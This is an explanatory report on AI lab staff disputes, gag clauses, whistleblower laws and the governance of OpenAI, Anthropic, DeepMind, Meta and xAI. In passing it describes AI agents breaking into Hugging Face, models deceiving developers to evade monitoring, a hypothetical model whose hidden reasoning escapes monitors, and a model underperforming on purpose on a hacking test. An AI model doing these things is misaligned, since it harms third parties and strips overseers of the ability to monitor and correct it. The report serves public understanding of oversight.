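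A win would not necessarily give staff a say over military contracts. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, and Google's lawyers are already relying on this limit. Staff might get further by seeking the right to refuse certain projects, which they can present as a condition of employment, but Google would have to agree to discuss it. The union's real power would come from the harm to DeepMind if its members left. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and that its management worries about people leaving.

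Google has been more accommodating towards another union, Prospect. In autumn 2026 it let Prospect recruit among about 7,000 of its British employees under a new law on workplace access. The agreement excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Prospect had already made a similar agreement with Meta, which has about 5,000 staff in Britain (ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

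### DeepMind's contracts and publication rules

When Liguori resigned, she revealed that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Kirsch published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had raised it formally with Google in September and that nothing had changed. Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause.

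On 30 October, soon after the clause became public, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who leave. On 3 November Google said it had dropped the lifelong part for new recruits, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Existing contracts did not change, though Steinhorn reports that Google is considering amending them. Like OpenAI's old exit papers, the clause could silence people even if Google never enforced it. One employee told The Washington Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*).

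Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind's paid non-competes in Britain lasted six months for some researchers on Gemini and a year for some senior researchers. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who was then at Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week in despair about these terms. Google said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

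The field changes so quickly that a researcher who sits out a year may find much of her knowledge out of date. That risk mainly deters people from moving to a competitor. A year's pay may even make it easier for someone to leave on principle, provided she can speak freely during that year.

The same month, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered strategic could face a six-month delay, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One researcher said DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked security papers. Many safety researchers would welcome a delay to a paper on how to build better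 models, since it may slow competitors, but delaying a paper about a model's weaknesses keeps other people from fixing them.

### Meta

The best-documented conflict in Meta's AI teams is between existing staff and new hires. In summer 2025 Meta put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI. It filled the most important team with recruits on very large pay packages. Business Insider reported that some longer-serving researchers threatened to leave over the difference in pay.

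Some of the newcomers were also unhappy. The Financial Times reported that, within days of arriving, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork to do so. Meta then named him chief scientist of the new division. Other recruits left within weeks.

On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. The cuts affected its long-established research laboratory, FAIR, and product and infrastructure teams, but not the team of new recruits. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Fewer conversations could also give staff fewer chances to object before a decision is made.

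Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who founded FAIR, announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company. He disagreed with Meta about research, believing that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Meta had also made him report to Wang, whom he later called inexperienced. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that Meta's staff had "fudged a little bit" the published test results of Llama 4, its 2025 model. Meta had earlier denied training the model on the test questions. LeCun's claim is relevant to safety, even though he wasn't complaining about danger, because a company that adjusts its performance scores could also adjust its safety scores.

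Most of what is known about internal safety debates at Meta concerns children and privacy. In August 2025 Reuters published internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was real, called those passages a mistake and removed them. According to court papers that New Mexico's attorney general made public in January 2026, members of Meta's safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots for minors. Meta said the state had chosen documents selectively.

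Some people inside Meta objected, and the public learned of it from a lawsuit about two years later. In October 2025, Meta also cut staff who reviewed new products for privacy and other risks, and said automated checks could handle the routine decisions.

### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 other people. Six of the 12 had left by mid-February 2026, and Business Insider reported at the end of March that Musk was the only one remaining. Few of them publicly criticised the company. Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that backs safety research, mentioned safety as part of his motivation but praised Musk. Greg Yang left because of illness. Musk attributed some of the 2026 departures to a reorganisation, and said he was rebuilding xAI because it had not been built right the first time.

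In July 2025, days after an earlier version of Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless. Both worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a report in August, perhaps partly because of the criticism.

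A worse failure came around the start of 2026, when X users got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. CNN reported that three members of xAI's already small safety team had left in the preceding weeks. xAI restricted image editing after governments in several countries intervened. In February one former employee told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI", and another said Musk wanted the model to be more "unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. Musk wrote on X that safety was everyone's job at xAI. The two sources were anonymous, but their description is consistent with the images Grok produced.

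SpaceX bought xAI that same month, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, making xAI a fifth of the combined company. Staff received about 0.143 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, so 1,000 xAI shares worth $75,460 became about 143 SpaceX shares of the same total value. A scandal that halved xAI's value would have halved an employee's holding before the merger, but would reduce it by only about 10% afterwards. Employees therefore have less to lose from an accident with Grok and less to gain from rushing out a new version.

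The merger added little oversight independent of Musk, who still controls the board. It led to more disclosure, though, because SpaceX has since gone public and must tell investors about major legal risks. xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status in 2024, according to CNBC. The company has agreed to a Pentagon contract comparable to Google's, Mint reports.

### Why fewer people resign publicly over safety

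Public resignations over the danger of losing control of AI have been rarer at these three labs than at OpenAI. The gap between DeepMind and OpenAI is smaller if military use counts as a safety issue, because Turner, Kirsch and Liguori resigned from DeepMind over it.

Strict contracts are the best-supported explanation for staff silence, at least at DeepMind. Its lifetime clause existed by 2024, and the public learned of it only when someone broke it. Liguori told the BBC that people were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk". But the clause did not stop her or Kirsch from speaking. British non-competes also cannot explain the silence of Meta's and xAI's staff in California, where such terms are generally void. Meta's non-disparagement case against Sarah Wynn-Williams did not involve its AI staff.

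Staff at a large parent company probably also have less leverage. Turner judged that Google would hardly notice if 100 research engineers quit, so he concentrated on Dean. At OpenAI in 2023, 747 people were nearly the whole company. This difference helps explain why staff at a large company might not organise a walkout, but people also resign to keep a clear conscience, which doesn't require leverage. If anything, leaving Google or Meta is financially easier, because former staff don't depend on the company for chances to sell their shares.

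Some evidence suggests that staff worry about different things. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States seemed more concerned about AI's threat to human existence than about military contracts. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Liguori thinks that attention to rogue models lets companies avoid responsibility for what they are choosing to do now. At Meta, LeCun spent years publicly dismissing the fear that AI would wipe out humanity, which may have put off applicants who shared it. xAI had few safety staff who could resign. None of this measures how concerned employees are, and no lab has published a survey that does.

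Lack of press attention is the weakest explanation. The BBC, The Washington Post and The Intercept covered the DeepMind dispute in autumn 2026, and journalists have followed Meta and xAI closely for years. But reporters may miss a safety motive when a departure looks like a business story. When Noam Shazeer, one of Google's most prominent AI researchers, left in June 2026, Fortune (2026) treated his departure mainly as a sign that Google might lose the AI race.

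## What protects employees who raise safety concerns?

Most US whistleblower laws protect employees who report illegal acts, such as a factory illegally polluting a river. They may not protect a researcher who is dismissed for saying that a new AI model is too dangerous to release, because there is often no law against releasing it.

Some laws also protect warnings about danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. At least two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would protect someone who took such a warning to the government.

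### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former lab employees complained about this gap on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

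1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. To create an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

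The fourth is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if a company has one, but wanted them to be free to go public if it doesn't.

Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI, and the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Of the five who still worked at a lab, only Nanda gave his name. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

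No lab appears to have publicly accepted all four requests. California has since made part of the second one compulsory.

### California's SB 53

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. In January, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research institute. Other labs have very probably passed it since.

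Any employee in California may report a breach of the law to the government, including a breach of SB 53, which requires the larger companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee can therefore report that her lab has broken its own published rules or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

Fewer employees have the right to report a danger that breaks no law. The California Legislature limited this right to those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Examples of such incidents are a loss of control that injures someone and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. LawAI thinks this right could extend to anyone who works on information security or to only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

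The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. An employee who expected a chatbot to harm hundreds of users one at a time would probably not meet the single-incident requirement. The attack on Hugging Face was the right kind of incident, but an employee who foresaw it might have struggled to show that she expected harm on the required scale.

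A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. The larger companies must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

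If a lab punishes an employee for making a protected report, SB 53 makes her case easier to prove than an ordinary dismissal claim. Suppose the lab dismisses her a week after the report, citing her use of an unapproved messaging app. She has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It could do so by showing that it had dismissed other people for using the same app.

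California's labor commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. The engineer who joined Anthropic in March 2025, whose grant was worth $4.4 million at the listing price, would still have had about $2.5 million unvested in December 2026. An employer that dismissed her then would normally keep those shares, and the maximum fine would be less than 0.5% of their value. A lawsuit is a better deterrent because she could claim damages and legal fees.

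SB 53 does not cover contractors, although labs often use them to test models. The California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty for other breaches from $10 million to $1 million. The senator who sponsored the bill later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Anthropic supported the bill.

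### Securities law, New York, Illinois and Europe

The securities rule behind the 2024 complaint against OpenAI prohibits companies from impeding reports to the SEC. It protects a report about AI danger only if the company may also have broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about its safeguards. The rule may be more useful to Anthropic's staff now that the company is listed and makes regular statements to the public markets.

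The SEC also lets whistleblowers stay anonymous if they use a lawyer, and may pay them 10% to 30% of any sanction above $1 million, according to Whistleblower Network News. If an employee's report led the SEC to fine a lab $20 million, the employee could receive $2 million to $6 million, enough to make up for a lot of lost equity.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not appear to have a whistleblower chapter like the one in California's SB 53. Staff in New York can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than SB 53 because it covers many contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if only one person might be hurt. Illinois also has a frontier law, but its general whistleblower law, which has protected reports of such dangers since 2025, is probably more important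 for staff.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors and former staff. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI notes would be valuable in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Whistleblowers must suspect a breach to be protected, but the AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, so ignoring such a risk can be illegal. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

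Most of DeepMind's staff work in London, outside the EU. British law protects a worker who reasonably believes she is reporting a danger to someone's health or safety in the public interest, even if no one has broken the law. It also voids any contract term that would stop her from making a protected report. When Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind, she revealed that her contract banned her from criticising Google for life. Google could not have used that ban to block a protected report.

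| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's danger provision | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger of a catastrophe | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| California's general law | All employees | Breaches of any law | Government agencies, managers, some colleagues |
| New York's general law | Employees and many contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers | Managers and public bodies |
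| US securities rule | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and some relatives | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer, authorities and sometimes the public |

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect staff nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Workers who won their cases would get their jobs back and double their lost pay. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill covers independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues attribute their inclusion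 to a later version.

Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by early November 2026. The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written to the health committee's chairman to back the bill. But only one of the health committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

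Grassley has since tried two ways around the committee. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that Senate Democrats voted on 14 July against starting debate, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that the House passed its own version on 22 July. In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent for his original bill, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. That attempt evidently failed, because Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

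The whistleblower bill's last chance of passing this year may be as part of the defence bill. Members of Congress were still trying to add other technology measures to the defence bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced. Someone will probably reintroduce the whistleblower bill, since it has sponsors from both parties and Democrats will control both chambers.

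Congress could also weaken the protection that staff already have. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The bill came from a larger draft that included whistleblower protections, but its authors split that draft into 11 bills, so Congress could pass the part that overrides state law without the part that protects staff.

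### What the labs promise their staff

OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024, months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can take concerns to managers, the legal team or an anonymous hotline. The policy bars retaliation and recognises staff's right to contact government agencies.

Anthropic made similar promises that month in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously tell the executive responsible for the policy that the company was breaking it. Complaints about that executive could go to the board. Anthropic also promised to protect people who used the process. The process was for reporting breaches of the policy, so it may not have covered concerns that the policy was too weak.

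Alphabet and Meta rely mainly on company-wide codes of conduct, which prohibit retaliation and provide a way to report misconduct. Google's code covers any "worker", which is broader than "employee" and should include contractors. But these codes deal with violations of the law or company policy, and an alarming test result may involve neither. xAI published the least about its protections. Its 2025 risk framework said in one sentence that employees had whistleblower protections if they told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

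All five labs except Meta have also accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. A code or policy is weaker than a statute, because a contractor or employee may not be able to sue over a broken promise. None of the labs appears to publish how many concerns it receives or what it does about them. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised information about employees' reports in 2027, but only those that reach his office.

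### Joan wants to talk to an outside assessor

Joan, the invented engineer, now tests models for dangerous behaviour at a large lab in San Francisco. Her colleagues plan to build a model that does more of its reasoning in internal calculations and writes less of it down. She thinks the lab's monitors would then miss signs that the model was planning an attack. She wants to tell an assessor about this risk at a nonprofit that evaluates the lab's models.

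She could start with her manager. Her job probably makes her a covered employee under SB 53, but the design would make a catastrophe harder to notice rather than cause one by itself. If she can say only that an unknown risk has grown somewhat, a court might decide that she had no reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger.

An employee who reports that a model's written reasoning can't be monitored is in a much stronger position if the lab's published safety framework promises that monitoring. The model could then put the lab in breach of the framework, and therefore of SB 53, and she would no longer have to show that dozens of people might die. She should read the framework closely before she reports anything.

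The anonymous channel is easier to use, because SB 53 requires only a good-faith belief. But few people know about the design, so the lab might guess who wrote the report, and LawAI points out that nothing explicitly stops the lab from trying to find out. Protection from retaliation still depends on the stricter "reasonable cause" test. The directors see reports only once a quarter, so the lab could finish training the model before they read the employee's report.

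Joan could write to the attorney general instead. The same test applies, but she could also face a trade-secret claim. US law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law, so she may not have this immunity if the danger she reports is legal. Under SB 53, her employer's contracts can't stop her from making a protected report, but no court appears to have decided whether that rule would defeat a federal trade-secret claim. The attorney general might not be able to do much anyway. According to LawAI, he has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law.

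An employee worried about a new model design could go to the SEC if the lab had told investors that it could read its models' reasoning while knowing that the design would prevent this. Otherwise her concern has nothing to do with securities law.

SB 53 does not protect Joan if she reports to the outside assessor, whom she originally wanted to tell. If she describes the design without permission, the lab can dismiss her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and perhaps sue her for disclosing a trade secret. If the lab has told her in writing that she may discuss it, talking to the assessor is part of her job. But the lab decides what that permission covers, and two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say their outside conversations were authorised. Joan's best option is probably to ask for written permission that names the assessor and the subject. If the lab refuses, she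 can at least report the refusal internally.

Telling a journalist would be riskier still, since SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. Moving to New York would help her only a little. She would not need to show a catastrophe there, but the law protects only reports to employers and public bodies, not reports to a nonprofit assessor.

### Secrecy and theft

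Companies object that secrecy also protects dangerous technology from theft. If Joan's assessor had poor security, a foreign government might steal her description and use it to build a powerful model that nobody can monitor. This is a good reason not to publish technical details. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

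The need to protect secrets is a much weaker reason to stop staff from talking to the government. Insiders may be the first to notice poor security at a lab, as Leopold Aschenbrenner said he did at OpenAI. Grassley's bill would protect people who report weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Officials can also keep reports confidential. California exempts employees' reports from its public-records law, and its attorney general must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them on.

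External reporting channels need to improve. LawAI found that California does not require its external channels to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and that the state needs more technical expertise to assess reports. Outside assessors may already have that expertise, so lawmakers could let employees report to approved assessors who have passed a security check and accepted a legal duty of confidentiality. The FRONTIER Act would require labs to submit to review by independent verification organisations, which could also receive these reports if Congress added them to the list of permitted recipients.

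## Have the disputes changed how the labs are governed?

OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms within a week of Vox's first article about them, almost certainly because of the article. Changes to boards and voting rights are harder to attribute to a dispute, even when they come soon after one, because they often have several causes, including what investors want before a stock-market listing. The evidence is stronger when a company reversed a plan it had already announced or gave the dispute as its reason.

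### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. The board gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards. Altman was one of its first members, so he was helping to review his own decisions. That September OpenAI turned it into a permanent oversight committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a launch over safety concerns.

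The resignations probably sped up the committee's creation more than they caused it. When OpenAI announced the committee, it also said it had begun training its next frontier model, which was a good reason for a review anyway. But it had also just disbanded its Superalignment team and needed to show that somebody senior was still responsible for safety. The committee doesn't replace that team, because its members are part-time directors who can stop a launch, while the team researched how to control future models.

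### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025 it said the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California, where the nonprofit operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both attorneys general supervise charities in their states.

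Investors wanted a more conventional company, so OpenAI would very likely have restructured without any dispute. But the opposition did change the terms. Musk was suing, former staff had filed a brief on his side, and the Not For Private Gain campaign had asked the attorneys general to step in. It is hard to say how much each mattered, because the attorneys general had to review the plan whether or not anyone complained.

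They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions. Besides following the rules on appointing directors and on ignoring shareholders' interests in safety decisions, OpenAI had to keep the safety committee under the nonprofit. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. For example, if those thresholds permitted the launch of any model that scored below 50 on a test of hacking skill, the committee could still block a model that scored 45 if testers suspected it had done badly on purpose.

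The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, although he may attend the company's board meetings. This partly addresses the complaint that the two boards were nearly identical. OpenAI also agreed to give notice of major governance changes and promised California it would stay in the state.

OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to renegotiate its terms. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so because its structure was making it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which makes him less likely to relax the terms soon.

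### Who votes at Anthropic?

On the day Anthropic listed, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission. The answer depends on five classes of stock, which Anthropic describes in its filing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, one vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
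| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, 50.1% in total | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |

The trust is older than most of the disputes. Anthropic says it created Class T when its Series C funding round closed in May 2023, six months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, so that crisis can't have led to the trust. The founders' quarrel with OpenAI in 2020 may have, since they had left a company whose leaders they didn't trust.

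Founder control is much newer and came with the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve it. No staff dispute seems to have been involved. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying its seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times contrasts it with SpaceX's, which gives power to Musk alone.

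Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. They keep this power even if they give away nearly all their other stock. The share's weight stays at 50.1% when Anthropic issues new shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the public shareholders in effect decide. For example, if three founders back a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, and 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the founders' votes also count in favour.

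The founders may give up their control ten years after the listing, and dissolving the company that holds their share could also end it. Their control also ends if fewer than three of them remain eligible for 90 days in a row, although Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking back the share, according to *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* (Libnanews, 2026). The trust would continue after the founders' control ended, until 85% of ordinary shareholders voted to end it or it chose to withdraw and the board agreed, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article about the filing. Anyone who gathered more than 15% of the votes could therefore stop shareholders from ending the trust.

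For now, the trust's majority is weaker than it looks. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty in late October, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had split. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

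The trustees' backgrounds also matter. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. These four could probably spot a chief executive who was misleading them about money or politics, but they would depend more on others to judge whether a safety test was any good.

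### How founders and staff could override the trust

One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a staff vote. Ifeng doesn't say which shares the staff would vote with, but Class E appears to exist for votes like this.

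Suppose the trust's directors are Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, and Dev has the designated seat. The three directors whom the founders elect want to launch a model in March. Ana, Ben and Carla want to wait until June because of a worrying test result. Dev sides with the founders' directors, and the board votes 4 to 3 to launch. The trustees decide that Dev has grown too close to management. They can't accuse him of misconduct, so they remove him without cause.

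The nominating committee refuses and asks the staff to vote. If each employee has one vote, a simple majority decides, and 4,000 of about 5,300 people take part, 2,001 votes are enough to win. If the committee wins, Dev stays and the launch goes ahead. If the trust wins, he leaves, and the board is split 3 to 3 until someone fills his seat. The committee could then refuse the trust's next choice as well and hold another vote.

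According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. They elect three of the seven directors, and a friendly director in the designated seat gives them a majority. The trust keeps its other three seats however the staff vote.

Daniela Amodei, a founder, also helps decide whether staff vote at all. She sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts companies controlled by one shareholder or group, as Anthropic is by its founders. Staff apparently can't call a vote themselves. If the trust removed a director they liked and the committee approved the removal, staff would have no say.

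TechCrunch saw a resemblance to 2023, when OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back, and suggested that Anthropic had written this kind of staff power into its rules. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic copied the episode. A formal vote would have some advantages over a letter that circulates for a day. It concerns one seat rather than the whole board, and the trustees could explain themselves first. A secret ballot would also protect staff who disagree with their colleagues.

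But staff would still have money at stake. Class E shares are worth nothing, but the employees who vote them may own a lot of other Anthropic stock, whose price could fall if the launch were delayed until June. Employees who joined because they worry about AI might vote for the delay anyway. The trust was supposed to give the decision to people with no financial interest in it, and the staff vote partly undoes that.

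### Staff at several labs act together

DeepMind's staff have asked for an independent ethics body since at least 2024, and Google hasn't agreed to one. Staff at any one lab are often told that if their employer holds back, a competitor won't.

In July 2026 AI lab staff tried to get around this with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,100 signatories when it was launched, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. That is a large number for an open letter, but even if all the signatories had worked at those two companies, they would have been only about an eighth of the combined workforce. (This uses headcounts from different months, so it is approximate.)

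The letter also put less pressure on employers than OpenAI's staff letter of 2023, whose signatories threatened to leave, so the company had to respond within days. A company can endorse a call for the whole industry to slow down without losing anything, because it need not act until the others do. An endorsement may still be useful, because employees can quote it to their managers later and a lab will find it harder to claim that only outsiders want slower progress.

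Two months later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the letter's. The letter may have made it easier for him to call publicly for slower progress, but he gave other reasons for changing his mind. The letter also has not bound Anthropic to slow down. According to thezvi, the company's filing indicates it will limit its pace only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is the main exception so far.

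### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's arrangement involves METR, and OpenAI has a pilot with METR and Redwood Research.

This is a bigger change than adding another board committee, because outside assessors usually see only what a lab chooses to show them. METR can find out what a finished model does by testing it, but someone inside the company could also notice that engineers had skipped a test or that a manager had rewritten an alarming summary.

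The attack on Hugging Face was probably the main cause. Amodei cited it, and OpenAI had already let METR examine some of its records that August. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers came later and concerned the terms, including how staff may talk to METR. Evaluators will learn less from employees who fear being fired for talking to them.

Labs also have reasons to withhold information. OpenAI, for example, wanted to protect its intellectual property during the August inquiry. A lab can reasonably keep a training method secret if a competitor could copy it, but that method may also determine whether people can read the model's reasoning, in which case the evaluator needs to know about it.

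Redactions cause a similar problem. If an evaluator writes 40 pages and the lab blacks out five, readers can't tell whether the missing pages describe computer chips or a failed safety test. The evaluator can help by saying publicly whether she has seen the full text, whether she agrees with each cut, and whether the cuts make her conclusions look different. Her statement is much less useful if the lab can edit it too.

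The evaluators may have little legal protection. California's SB 53 leaves out contractors, so it probably would not protect a METR employee against Anthropic or OpenAI. If she found a danger and the lab refused to let her publish, she might have to choose between keeping her confidentiality agreement and warning the public.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

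Some signatories already do most of what the accord calls for. OpenAI has had a safety committee since 2024, and KSL reports that Anthropic's board has one for safety and risk. The accord could make more difference at Meta or xAI, which have said less about outside scrutiny of their models. But Zuckerberg and Musk control the votes that elect the directors who would sit on a safety committee.

An auditor's job is also narrower than an embedded evaluator's. If a lab says it runs 20 safety tests before every launch, an auditor can check the records to see whether it ran them all. That would have been useful at OpenAI, where employees had warned that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly. But an auditor who only checks the lab against its own list may never ask whether the list should include other tests.

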